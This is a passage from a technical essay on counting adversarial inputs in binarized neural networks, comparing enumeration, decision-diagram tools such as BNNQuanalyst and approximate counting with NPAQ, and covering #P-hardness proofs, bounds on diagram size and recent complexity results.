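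At that speed, a single core would need about 4 seconds for the ball of radius 4 and 79 seconds for the ball of radius 5. BNNQuanalyst took 64 and 734 seconds with 39 workers. All 20 cores together could enumerate about 20 million inputs per second. The next table shows the enumeration speed needed to match BNNQuanalyst with 39 workers on several MNIST networks.

| Network | Radius | Inputs in the ball | Seconds, BNNQuanalyst | Inputs per second needed to match |
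|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:100:50:10 | 4 | 4.1 million | 44.7 | 92,000 |
| 100:100:10 | 5 | 79 million | 734 | 108,000 |
| 100:50:20:10 | 5 | 79 million | 50.1 | 1.6 million |
| 400:100:10 | 4 | 1.06 billion | 401 | 2.6 million |
| 784:100:10 | 4 | 15.7 billion | 1,962 | 8.0 million |
| 784:50:50:50:50:10 | 4 | 15.7 billion | 37.9 | 414 million |
| 784:50:50:50:50:10 | 5 | 2.45 trillion | 272 | 9.0 billion |

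For the networks with 100 inputs, enumeration should be much the faster method. For 400:100:10 and 784:100:10 at radius 4, the two methods are probably closer in speed. These networks have more weights in the first block, which slows enumeration down. However, flipping one pixel changes each of that block's sums by exactly 2, so a program can update the sums instead of recomputing them. For 784:50:50:50:50:10, enumeration would be much the slower method.

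Enumeration would also do well in the regions with free bits. A region with 25 free bits contains 33.6 million inputs, which a single core could enumerate in 34 seconds at the same speed. BNNQuanalyst took longer than that for nine of the 12 networks, despite using 39 workers.

The result for 36:15:10:10 over the full input space is harder to beat by enumeration. BNNQuanalyst covered 68.7 billion inputs in 111 seconds, or 620 million per second. The network's first block can produce at most 32,768 output strings, so an enumeration program could compute the label for each string in advance and then compute only the 15 first-block neurons for each input. To match BNNQuanalyst's speed, each core would still have to process 31 million inputs per second, which leaves 71 clock cycles per input. A carefully written program might manage that, but only narrowly.

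The exact counts for the 100-input networks are still correct, and an analyst can use a diagram to answer further questions about the region, such as which pixels settle a decision. But if the analyst only wants the number of adversarial inputs within four or five flips of a 100-pixel image, building a diagram is probably the slower way to get it.

### Where the diagrams do better

The network 784:50:50:50:50:10 shows how a diagram can stay small in a huge region. For one image of a 0, the diagram of the predicted class has 2,347 nodes at radius 2, 3,125 at radius 3 and 3,901 at radius 4. All three numbers equal

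(784 − r)(r + 1) + 1,

where r is the radius. The grid that describes the Hamming ball has (784 − r)(r + 1) internal nodes, and the remaining node is a leaf. (The formula for the grid given earlier counts two leaves, but CUDD stores only one.) The diagram of the class is therefore the same size as the diagram of the region.

The sizes match because the network gives every input in the ball the same label, so the class and the region are the same set. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the network is robust around this image. At radius 4 the ball contains 15.7 billion inputs, and building the diagram took 20 seconds on one core. Enumerating the inputs on all 20 cores, at a total of 20 million per second, would take 13 minutes.

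A case like this has no adversarial inputs to count. A yes/no verifier that proves the network robust gives the same answer, so the example gives little evidence of how well diagrams count when the network's label varies.

The BDD4BNN experiments provide better evidence. Zhang and colleagues list the exact number of inputs in each class for the network 784:30:50:50:50:10 and balls of radius 4. Eight of the ten balls contain a single class. The other two do not:

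| Image at the centre | Labelled 1 | Labelled 2 | Labelled 3 | Labelled 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,939,606,785 | 2,762,267,796 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 721,872 | 0 | 10,938,034,150 | 4,763,118,559 |

Around the image of the 1, the network labels almost 18% of the inputs as 2. Around the image of the 5, it labels most inputs as 3, including the image itself. It labels only one input in about 22,000 as 1, but the diagram still gives the exact number of these inputs. The analysis took an average of 6.6 seconds per image on one core.

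At radius 6, each ball contains about 319 trillion inputs. BDD4BNN finished all ten images for this network, in four minutes on average. Enumeration at 20 million inputs per second would take about six months per image. This is the clearest case in which the diagrams gave an exact count where enumeration was impractical, though eight of the ten balls still contained only one class.

A rough calculation suggests why these regions are easier than those of the 100-input networks. Four flips can change a first-block neuron's sum by at most 8. If the weights were random, the sum would typically be about 28 away from zero with 784 inputs, but only about 10 with 100 inputs. Four flips would then leave most first-block neurons unchanged in the larger network but could change more than half of them in the smaller one. Trained weights are not random, so this is only an indication.

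The clearest gains over enumeration so far are for networks with both full-size inputs and narrow layers, and only for images that differ from the original in a few pixels. The failures of 784:100:10 at radius 5 show that having many inputs does not guarantee such gains.

### Larger networks and newer work

No exact count for a larger BNN seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing solver-based methods work only for "toy-sized BNNs with hundreds of neurons and a few layers". Their method is faster on such networks but gives approximate counts.

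*Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) searches for an adversarial input instead of counting them all. It treats the search as an optimization problem and tests this method on MNIST images of 5 by 5, 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 pixels. Its two solvers found different adversarial inputs for the same image, so at least two exist, but this does not show the total number.

Low-bit networks in practical use are much larger than those in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and most are not fully binarized. The experimental network with the most weights, 784:100:10, has about 79,000, while binary vision networks such as XNOR-Net and ReActNet have millions. These vision networks classify colour photographs and keep their first and last layers at higher precision. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for such networks, has about 1.2 million bits.

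Low-bit language models are even further beyond the reach of exact counting. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 models have weights of −1, 0 and +1, but their 8-bit activations rule out direct encoding at any model size. The version released in 2025 also has about two billion parameters, roughly 25,000 times the number of weights in the 784:100:10 network.

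## Why does exact counting become infeasible?

A single neuron is easy to count for. If it outputs +1 when at least k of its n literals are true, it does so on

C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)

inputs, because C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i literals are true. A Hamming ball needs only a slightly longer sum. Suppose t literals are true at the centre. Flipping p of those and q of the others leaves t − p + q true, so we add up C(t, p) · C(n − t, q) over all pairs with p + q ≤ r and t − p + q ≥ k.

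Exact counting is still feasible for two neurons that read the same inputs. Their weights agree at s input positions and differ at the other d. If a of the first neuron's literals are true where the weights agree and b are true where they differ, the first neuron has a + b true literals and the second has a + d − b. Each pair (a, b) occurs for C(s, a) · C(d, b) input vectors.

In the small network worked by hand earlier, the weights agree on x₁ and x₃ and differ on x₂, so s = 2 and d = 1. Class A needs at least one neuron with two true literals. For either value of b, this happens when a = 2 (2 inputs in total) or a = 1 (4 inputs in total), which again gives six inputs.

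Each additional neuron can split every group in two. With seven neurons, 64 inputs can end up in 64 groups of one, and the method is then no better than enumerating the inputs.

### Turning a formula into a network

Could a cleverer method count quickly for every BNN? Almost certainly not, because BNNs can represent arbitrary logical formulas. The standard #P-hard problem is to count the solutions of a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is a list of clauses that must all be true. A clause is a list of literals of which at least one must be true. Baluta and colleagues prove that counting for BNNs is #P-hard by turning any such formula into a network. With two corrections, the proof goes as follows:

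1. Give the network one input for each variable, with +1 for true and −1 for false.
2. Add one neuron for each clause. Its weight is +1 for a variable that appears in the clause, −1 for a variable that appears negated, and 0 for all others. If the clause has m literals, the bias is m − 1. When every literal is false, the sum is −m + m − 1 = −1, so the neuron outputs −1. Each true literal raises the sum by 2, so one is enough for an output of +1.
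3. Add a neuron that reads all c clause neurons with weight +1 and has bias −c. Its sum reaches zero only when every clause is true.

The last neuron outputs +1 on exactly as many inputs as the formula has solutions. For the clauses "x₁ or not-x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", the clause neurons compute x₁ − x₂ + 1 and x₂ + x₃ + 1, and the last neuron adds their outputs and subtracts 2. Four of the eight inputs satisfy both clauses, and the network accepts the same four. The network needs only one neuron per clause and one more at the end, so a fast method for counting the inputs a BNN accepts would also count a formula's solutions quickly.

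The construction above corrects two errors in the published proof. In step 2, the proof sets the clause neuron's bias to m, which would make the neuron output +1 on every input. It also gives each occurrence of a variable its own input. The two clauses above would then have four separate inputs, and 3 · 3 = 9 of the 16 settings would satisfy them. Any other two clauses of two literals would also give 9, so the count could not be used to tell such formulas apart. Baluta's later version of the proof, in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), contains both errors, but neither affects the theorem.

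### Doing without zero weights

The proof uses weights of 0 so that a clause neuron can ignore variables outside its clause. Some definitions of a BNN allow zero weights, but the strict definition requires every weight to be +1 or −1, so every neuron reads every input. The theorem still holds under the strict definition, but the network has to be larger.

Each clause gets two sets of weights. On the variables in the clause, the first set matches the signs of the literals and the second reverses them. On all other variables, both sets are +1. If T of the clause's m literals are true, the first set has T true literals within the clause and the second has m − T. Both sets have the same number outside the clause, so the first total minus the second is 2T − m, whatever the other variables are.

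A neuron outputs only whether its total reaches a threshold, so we need several neurons to pass on the total itself. With n variables, we use n neurons for each set of weights, with thresholds 1 to n, and the number that output +1 equals the total.

We then make two identical copies of every neuron. In the next block, a clause's neuron has weight +1 on both copies of each neuron in the first set and −1 on both copies of each neuron in the second. The clause's neuron also has weight +1 on one copy and −1 on the other for each neuron that belongs to another clause, so those inputs cancel. Its weighted sum is 8T − 4m before the bias is added. A bias of 4m − 4 makes the total 8T − 4, which is at least zero exactly when T is at least 1.

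This takes 4n neurons per clause in the first block. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 160,000 of them, compared with 400 when zero weights are allowed. The number of neurons is still polynomial in the size of the formula, so counting is #P-hard for strictly binarized networks too.

### What the theorem covers

The proof concerns counting over all possible inputs, but it also applies to regions where some bits are fixed and the rest are free, because the fixed bits only shift each neuron's bias. The theorem doesn't apply to a Hamming ball of fixed radius r, because the ball contains on the order of n^r inputs, which can be enumerated in polynomial time. Enumeration can still take far too long, as with the 319 trillion inputs within six flips of a 784-pixel image.

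The theorem also limits compilation. Counting is fast once a diagram exists, so no compiler can turn every BNN into a diagram in polynomial time unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time. The same limit applies to sentential decision diagrams, tensor trains and any other representation on which counting is fast, although some of them may be much smaller than a BDD for a particular network.

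### An upper bound on the size of a diagram

Counting is hard in general, but the diagram stays small when the first block has few neurons. The later blocks receive only the first block's outputs, and each neuron's output depends only on how many of its literals are true. So if two settings of the first i inputs give every neuron in the first block the same number of true literals so far, they lead to the same node.

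Each running total lies between 0 and i, so there are at most (i + 1)^h combinations. There are also only 2^i ways to set i bits. A level of the diagram therefore has at most

min(2^i, (i + 1)^h)

nodes, however many blocks follow and however wide they are. Over all levels, the diagram has at most n^(h+1) nodes besides the leaves, which is polynomial if h is fixed. With 100 inputs and two neurons in the first block, the limit is a million.

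The same argument lets us count without a diagram. We keep a table of how many settings produce each combination of totals and update it one input at a time. After the last input, we run the later blocks once for each combination.

We can tighten the bound because a neuron's exact total no longer matters once its output is certain. With R inputs left and a threshold of k, the output is still undecided only if the total lies between k − R and k − 1. Each neuron therefore has at most R undecided totals and two decided cases, so a level also has at most (R + 2)^h nodes.

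We can test these bounds on 64:10:10, the smallest network on which BNNQuanalyst failed over the full input space. The first bound hardly helps, because (i + 1)^10 is smaller than 2^i only after 60 of the 64 inputs. The second falls below 2^i after 45 inputs, and the two together allow about 76 trillion nodes for each class.

The real diagrams may be much smaller than the bounds allow. For the network 36:15:10:10, which the tool finished, the bounds allow about 18 billion nodes per class, but the actual average was 15 million, about 1,200 times fewer. If the bounds were equally loose for 64:10:10, each class would still need about 60 billion nodes, too many for a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory. This extrapolates from only one network, but it makes the failure unsurprising.

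The bounds are useless for wide layers. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons in the first block, both (i + 1)^100 and (R + 2)^100 are at least 2^i once the first input has been tested, so the bounds do not rule out a diagram as large as a full decision tree.

### Functions that have no small diagram

We need lower bounds, rather than upper bounds, to show that a diagram has to be large. Some are known that don't depend on any unproved assumption.

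A single neuron with large weights can require an exponentially large diagram if its inputs are tested in a bad order. Let half of the n input bits encode a binary number X and the other half a number Y. A neuron with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on for X, and −1, −2, −4 and so on for Y, can output +1 exactly when X ≥ Y. If the diagram tests all of X first, every value of X needs its own node, because any two values a < b give different outputs when Y = b. The diagram then has at least 2^(n/2) nodes, which matches the general upper limit for one neuron that *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* cites.

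Testing the bits of X and Y in pairs, with the most significant pair first, reduces this diagram to a few nodes per pair. For some other neurons, no order keeps the diagram small. In the 1990s, Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima found threshold functions that need at least on the order of 2^(√n/2) nodes under every order. This expression is only 32 for n = 100 but about 10^15 for n = 10,000.

These results do not apply to a BNN's neurons, whose diagrams are always small. A BNN's diagram becomes large only when it combines many neurons. An example is the hidden weighted bit function, for which Bryant proved an exponential lower bound in 1991. It counts the ones in the input, and if there are s of them, it outputs bit number s. (If there are none, it outputs 0.)

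A small network can compute this function if we allow zero weights. In the first block, n neurons test whether the input has at least 1, 2, …, n ones, and another n neurons each copy one bit. In the second block, neuron j outputs +1 when the input has at least j ones but not at least j + 1, and bit j is 1. A final neuron checks whether any of these outputs is +1. For 100 inputs, the network has 301 neurons.

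To see why no variable order gives a small diagram, we can take n = 100 and stop after testing any 60 bits. Positions 11 to 50 and positions 51 to 90 together contain 80 bits. At most 40 of these are untested, so at least one of the two ranges contains at least 20 tested bits. We choose 20 tested bits from that range and set ten of them to 1.

- If they are in the lower range, set the other 40 tested bits to 0. The input so far has ten ones, and the 40 untested bits can bring the total to any number from 10 to 50.
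- If they are in the upper range, set the other 40 tested bits to 1. The input so far has 50 ones, and the untested bits can bring the total to any number from 50 to 90.

Two different choices of the ten bits must differ at some position p in the range. We can set the untested bits so that the input has exactly p ones. The output is then bit p, which differs between the two choices, so they cannot share a node. The diagram therefore needs at least C(20, 10) = 184,756 nodes. A computer can store that many, but with 500 inputs the same argument gives a minimum of C(100, 50), or about 10^29.

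Yet the inputs on which this function outputs one are easy to count. Among inputs with s ones, bit s is a one in C(n − 1, s − 1) cases. Adding these up for s from 1 to n gives 2^(n−1), exactly half of all inputs. The function also has polynomial-size diagrams if different paths may test the bits in different orders. So a lower bound on the size of ordered diagrams can rule out counting with those diagrams, but not counting by other methods.

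All of these networks and functions were designed to be difficult, so although the results prove that no compiler to ordered BDDs can keep the diagram small for every BNN, they do not show that a network trained to read digits is a hard case. In measurements on trained networks, the diagrams for 36:15:10:10 were far smaller than the upper bound, whereas those for 100:100:10 were not much smaller than a list of the inputs in the ball. No theorem predicts which of these a newly trained network will resemble.

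### Searching for a good order

Where the variable order does matter, a good one is hard to find. Tang and colleagues point out that n inputs have n! possible orders, which is about 9 × 10^157 for 100 inputs.

Bollig and Wegener proved in 1996 that deciding whether a given diagram can be shrunk to a given size by reordering its variables is NP-complete. Sieling later proved that getting within a constant factor of the smallest size is NP-hard. Practical tools therefore use heuristics. The best-known one, sifting, moves one variable at a time through all positions and leaves it where the diagram is smallest. Sifting only works on a diagram that already fits in memory, so it is of limited use when the difficulty is building the diagram.

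It isn't clear how much a better variable order would shrink the diagrams for BNNs. In a circuit, one can often place related variables next to each other, but in a fully connected first block every neuron reads every input. Finding the best order is a separate difficulty from #P-hardness, and even with the best order, the diagram could still be exponentially large.

### Exact counts, relative error and additive error

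An estimate may be much easier to get than an exact count, depending on what kind of error we accept. For example, one network with 100 binary inputs might have no adversarial inputs, while another has exactly one among the 2^100 possible inputs.

An exact count has to be right to the last digit, which here means distinguishing 0 from 1. Counting this precisely is #P-hard. Toda proved in 1989 that a fast method for exact counting would also give a fast way to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever harder classes of problems that starts with NP.

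An estimate within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count is zero when the count is zero and positive otherwise, so we can tell from it whether a solution exists. The construction with clause neurons shows that deciding this is NP-hard. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no randomized method can guarantee such an estimate in polynomial time for all BNNs unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for all NP problems.

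Accepting a cruder estimate does not make approximate counting easier. If we place ten copies of a network side by side, each with its own inputs, the number of cases in which all ten have the property is the original count to the tenth power. Estimating that number within a factor of 2 and taking the tenth root gives the original count within a factor of 2^(1/10), or about 7%.

Approximating a count to within a relative error is still considered easier than counting exactly. A randomized algorithm can achieve any fixed relative error in polynomial time if it can call an oracle that instantly solves NP problems. This is the now standard form of a theorem Stockmeyer proved in 1983. Approximate model counters use a SAT solver as the oracle, as Baluta describes.

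Some #P-hard counts can even be estimated without an oracle. For a single neuron with large weights, exact counting is #P-hard because it is equivalent to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit. But polynomial-time algorithms, including a simple one that Dyer published in 2003, can estimate this count to any chosen relative error.

Sampling easily gives an estimate with a small additive error for any network, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network or the region. But such an estimate cannot tell the two networks in the example apart, because an error of only one percentage point corresponds to about 10^28 of the 2^100 inputs.

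### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard or #P-hard problem is unlikely, but hardness alone doesn't establish how much time the problem needs. To estimate that, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, deciding whether a CNF formula with three literals per clause has a solution takes at least 2^(δn) time for some fixed δ > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH with algorithms their models had found.

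Both algorithms count solutions exactly. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, they take

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

time for any fixed number of literals per clause. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so the counting version of the hypothesis, #ETH, is false as well.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates how one of OpenAI's methods counts solutions, using the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", which have five. Because the clauses share x₂, we can't count each one separately and multiply. The method therefore replaces x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number we can vary. It scores each clause with a polynomial, multiplies the scores, and sums the products over all inputs, which gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause contains only x₃,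 so the sum is a product of two separate counts, 3 · 1 = 3. From this value and the slope of −2, we can work back to the original formula at T = 0 and get the true count of 5. For large formulas, the difficulty is computing the slopes and higher derivatives efficiently.

The #P-hardness proof and the lower bounds on diagram size do not assume ETH, so they remain valid. The new running time is far from polynomial, and P versus NP is still open. But ETH no longer supports the claim that counting over a BNN's n inputs must take 2^(δn) time.

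The Satisfiability Hypothesis, a slightly weaker claim that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, can take its place. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to ruling out 2^(n^(1−ε)) time, for every ε > 0, for deciding satisfiability of formulas with three literals per clause. They prove the same equivalence for the counting versions. The new algorithms are consistent with both hypotheses. Since the clause construction preserves the number of variables and the number of solutions, the counting hypothesis would also rule out counting in 2^(n^(1−ε)) time for BNNs of polynomial size.

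Reducing the exponent of enumeration by even a fixed fraction may be impossible. The new algorithms need a fixed limit on the number of literals per clause. Brunner and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether any algorithm can handle clauses of unlimited length in 2^((1−ε)n) time, apart from a polynomial factor. A clause neuron can read any number of inputs, so a counting method that ran this fast for all BNNs would give such an algorithm.

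The new algorithms make no practical difference yet. Dias and Lima worked out the constants in OpenAI's sharper proof and found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, it guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves Anthropic's algorithm and compares it with the best earlier ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the improved algorithm would outperform them from about 2^420 clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

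These algorithms also handle dense BNNs poorly. Writing a neuron with n inputs as short clauses requires on the order of n extra variables, so a first block with 100 inputs and 50 neurons adds thousands of variables to the original 100. The algorithms' running time depends on all of these variables, whereas the running time of enumeration depends only on the 100 inputs.

Treating each neuron as a single gate avoids the extra variables. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, extend OpenAI's method to circuits with symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are true. A BNN neuron is such a gate once we negate the inputs with weight −1. In their method, a gate with d inputs multiplies the work by d + 1, so h first-block neurons multiply it by (n + 1)^h, the same expression as in the bound on diagram size.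 For 100 inputs and 50 neurons, that factor is about 10^100, whereas enumeration checks only about 10^30 inputs.

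## How does approximate model counting compare with the exact diagram?

Approximate model counting estimates the number of adversarial inputs without building a representation of all of them. It randomly narrows the set to a few dozen inputs, lists those with a SAT solver, and scales the count back up. Baluta and colleagues applied the method to BNNs in 2019 with NPAQ, the first tool to estimate such counts for neural networks with a proven bound on the error.

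### From a network to an estimate

NPAQ first writes the network and the property as one formula in conjunctive normal form. It turns each neuron's cardinality constraint into a sorting circuit that moves the true literals to the front, so the k-th output is true exactly when at least k literals are true. These circuits add many variables. For the network 100:100:10 and a ball of radius 2, Zhang and colleagues report a formula with 717,590 variables, only 100 of which are input bits.

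These extra variables can distort the count. The condition "x₁ and x₃ are both true" has one solution. NPAQ's circuit for it has two outputs, y₁ for "at least one is true" and y₂ for "both are true". The formula requires only y₂ to be true, and its clauses leave y₁ free to be true or false, so the formula has two solutions. NPAQ avoids the error by counting only the distinct settings of the input bits, which is called projected counting. Baluta and colleagues prove that the projected count equals the true count for their encoding.

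The next step is to add random parity constraints. Coin tosses decide which input bits each constraint includes and whether the number of ones among them must be even or odd. Each solution satisfies such a constraint with probability 1/2, and for any two different solutions these events are independent. After m constraints, about one solution in 2^m is left. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) traces the idea to Valiant's work on formulas with a single solution.

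NPAQ passes its formulas to ApproxMC, a counter whose first version dates from 2013. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, set out the algorithm as follows:

1. Look for solutions of the original formula. If there are fewer than a set threshold, report their exact number.
2. Otherwise, draw random parity constraints and find the smallest number m of them that leaves fewer solutions than the threshold.
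3. List the solutions that are left. If there are c, the estimate for this round is c · 2^m.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new constraints, and report the median of the estimates.

Suppose a ball contains 869,715 adversarial inputs, the average for the network 100:100:50:10 at radius 4, and the threshold is 73. Thirteen constraints leave about 106 of these inputs, which is above the threshold, and fourteen leave about 53. If 53 are left, the estimate is 53 · 16,384 = 868,352. If 60 happen to be left, it is 983,040, which is 13% too high.

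The solver lists a similar number of solutions whether the formula has a thousand or 10^18. Consistent with this, Baluta and colleagues found that the proportion of inputs with the property had no significant effect on NPAQ's running time.

### What the guarantee allows

If N is the true count, the algorithm guarantees that

N/(1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) · N

with probability at least 1 − δ. NPAQ's default settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, and the later experiments on BNNs use the same values. With them, the estimate can be anywhere from 44% below the true count to 80% above it, and there may be a one-in-five chance that it is further off still.

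Taking the median of nine rounds keeps the failure probability below δ = 0.2. A single round can miss the permitted range with a probability of up to 0.36, but the median misses it only if at least five rounds do, which has a probability of at most 0.19. With seven rounds, the failure probability could be almost 0.22, so nine is the smallest odd number of rounds that meets the requirement.

Such a loose tolerance makes it hard to compare networks. If one network has three times as many adversarial inputs as another, both estimates can be within the guarantee and still put the two networks in the wrong order. Only a ratio above 1.8², or 3.24, rules this out.

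A tighter tolerance costs more because the solver has to list more solutions in each round. The threshold is

9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)²,

which is about 72 for ε = 0.8 (the tool uses 73) and about 1,299 for ε = 0.1. Baluta and colleagues tried both settings on three queries and found that the tighter one took 16 times as long on average. Reducing δ from 0.2 to 0.01 as well made two of the queries almost five times slower again, at around 15 hours each, and the third exceeded the 24-hour limit.

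Actual errors are usually much smaller than the guarantee allows. As *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) explains, the guarantee uses a bound on the variance, which holds because each pair of solutions is independent. The number of solutions left has a variance no larger than its mean, so if the mean is 50, the standard deviation is at most about 7, or 14% of the mean. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, taking the median of nine rounds reduces this to about 6%. The guarantee has to hold even when the errors don't follow a bell curve, so it allows for much larger ones.

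Some newer variants give up part of the guarantee for speed. Parity constraints that include fewer bits are easier for the solver but give a weaker bound on the variance. ApproxMC7 is faster than its predecessor, but according to *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) it is correct only for ε above 1, so its counts may be off by more than a factor of two.

### What NPAQ found

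Baluta and colleagues trained 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters and encoded questions about the networks as 1,056 formulas. NPAQ solved 1,025 of these, or 97.1%, using one processor core and at most 24 hours for each. Of the 31 failures, 27 involved the largest architecture, which has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons.

To test robustness, they used 30 MNIST images of 10 by 10 pixels. The table shows the average percentage of adversarial inputs. The reported counts and percentages imply that the columns for three, four and five flips each cover only inputs with exactly that many flips.

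| Hidden neurons | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% (26 of 30) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% (29 of 30) | 21.2% (26 of 30) | 38.7% (13 of 30) |

In Baluta and colleagues' results, the most accurate network has the most adversarial inputs only at five flips, where its average leaves out 17 of the 30 images. At every smaller number of flips, the network with 50 and 20 hidden neurons has more. They nevertheless conclude that the most accurate network also has the most adversarial inputs.

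They also tested adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to the training data to make a network more robust. In 11 of 16 cases, the retrained network had a higher estimated number of adversarial inputs within two flips than the original. The estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.86, which is too small for the guarantee to establish which network has more. Checking every input would have shown which has more, since each ball contains only 5,051 inputs.

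The trojan experiments covered much larger regions. For each network trained with a trojan, Baluta and colleagues counted how many of the 2^96 possible images with the trigger pattern got the attacker's chosen label. The results often differed greatly from the attack's success on test images. One network gave the chosen label to 77.7% of the test images with the trigger but to only 0.19% of all possible ones. For each of 20 combinations of architecture and label, they compared three stages of training. The stage with the highest success on test images also had the highest count in only ten cases. Nearly all of the 2^96 images look like random static, however, so the test result matters more to an attacker who wants to disguise real images.

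The fairness test used four networks trained on 66-bit census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Changing only the person's marital status, gender or race changed the prediction for about 19% of all possible records on average. The direction of the effect varied between networks. Changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income more often than it lowered it in the smallest network (18.7% against 6.6%), but less often in the largest (5.8% against 10.2%).

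The fairness results also provide a rough check on NPAQ's accuracy. For each network and feature, NPAQ separately estimated the percentages of records for which the prediction stayed the same, rose or fell. The estimates add up to between 98.4 and 103.1, close to the true total of 100, so the errors were probably small. The check is weak for the smaller percentages, because records with an unchanged prediction make up most of each total.

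NPAQ's trojan and fairness queries are the strongest case for approximate counting. NPAQ answered 55 of the 60 trojan queries, which had 96 free bits, and all 36 fairness queries, which had 66. Regions of that size are too large to enumerate, and BNNQuanalyst failed on a network with 64 free bits and only ten hidden neurons. However, most of the fractions NPAQ estimated were large enough that random sampling could have estimated them too.

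### NPAQ against BNNQuanalyst

Zhang and colleagues compared the two tools in 2023 on 360 tasks, one for each combination of four MNIST networks, 30 images, and balls of radius 2, 3 and 4. Three of the networks have the same layer sizes as three of NPAQ's, and the fourth is 784:50:50:50:50:10. NPAQ ran with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, and each task had an eight-hour limit.

BNNQuanalyst solved all 360 tasks and NPAQ solved 294. The table gives average times in seconds for the tasks that NPAQ solved. The last column shows how far NPAQ's average count was above the exact one.

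| Network | Radius | Solved by NPAQ | NPAQ | BNNQuanalyst, CUDD | BNNQuanalyst, 39 workers | NPAQ's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:100:10 | 2 | 30 of 30 | 317 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.6% |
| 100:100:10 | 3 | 30 of 30 | 1,143 | 21.8 | 2.43 | 4.4% |
| 100:100:10 | 4 | 30 of 30 | 4,090 | 707 | 38.1 | 1.9% |
| 100:50:20:10 | 2 | 30 of 30 | 149 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 2.6% |
| 100:50:20:10 | 3 | 30 of 30 | 427 | 2.23 | 0.89 | 1.5% |
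| 100:50:20:10 | 4 | 30 of 30 | 2,102 | 67.7 | 3.82 | 3.1% |
| 100:100:50:10 | 2 | 30 of 30 | 478 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.2% |
| 100:100:50:10 | 3 | 30 of 30 | 2,762 | 57.2 | 4.03 | 5.4% |
| 100:100:50:10 | 4 | 28 of 30 | 5,197 | 1,285 | 43.8 | 3.3% |
| 784:50:50:50:50:10 | 2 | 16 of 30 | 14,355 | 8.94 | 28.0 | 7.4% |
| 784:50:50:50:50:10 | 3 | 7 of 30 | 20,029 | 10.7 | 44.3 | 0% |
| 784:50:50:50:50:10 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 22,538 | 10.1 | 36.6 | 0% |

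With CUDD, which runs on a single core, BNNQuanalyst was between 3 and 2,226 times faster than NPAQ. The difference was largest on the network with 784 inputs, where NPAQ's formulas have 5.8 million variables. At radii 3 and 4, NPAQ solved only ten tasks for this network, and none of the ten had any adversarial inputs to count.

On the 100-input networks, BNNQuanalyst's lead over NPAQ shrank quickly as the radius grew. For 100:100:10, going from radius 2 to radius 4 made the ball about 800 times larger. BNNQuanalyst's time with CUDD rose about 900-fold, while NPAQ's rose only 13-fold. If both trends continued, the tools would take about equally long at radius 5 on a single core. With 39 workers, BNNQuanalyst would still be well ahead, but a fair comparison would also run NPAQ's nine rounds in parallel.

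All 294 of NPAQ's estimates were within 20% of the exact count. Its guarantee is much looser, since it allows errors of up to 80%, and about a fifth of the estimates could have even larger errors. Where there were adversarial inputs, NPAQ's averages were always slightly too high.

The developers of BNNQuanalyst ran this comparison themselves and chose regions that suit their tool. Most of the regions are also small enough to enumerate. At the earlier estimate of a million inputs per second, a single core would enumerate a ball of radius 4 around a 100-bit image in about four seconds, far less than either tool took on a single core. The comparison shows that direct encoding is better than NPAQ at these tasks, but it does not test either tool on the huge regions in the trojan and fairness queries.

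Zhang and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches on one image and the same 12 combinations of network and radius. Building a diagram from NPAQ's formula instead of from the network took more than eight hours in every case. They also converted BNNQuanalyst's diagram into a formula for the approximate counter. For 100:100:10, this halved the counting time to 147 seconds at radius 2 but made counting more than ten times slower at radius 3. At radius 4, the formula had 45 million clauses and the counter ran out of time.

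### Keeping the neurons whole

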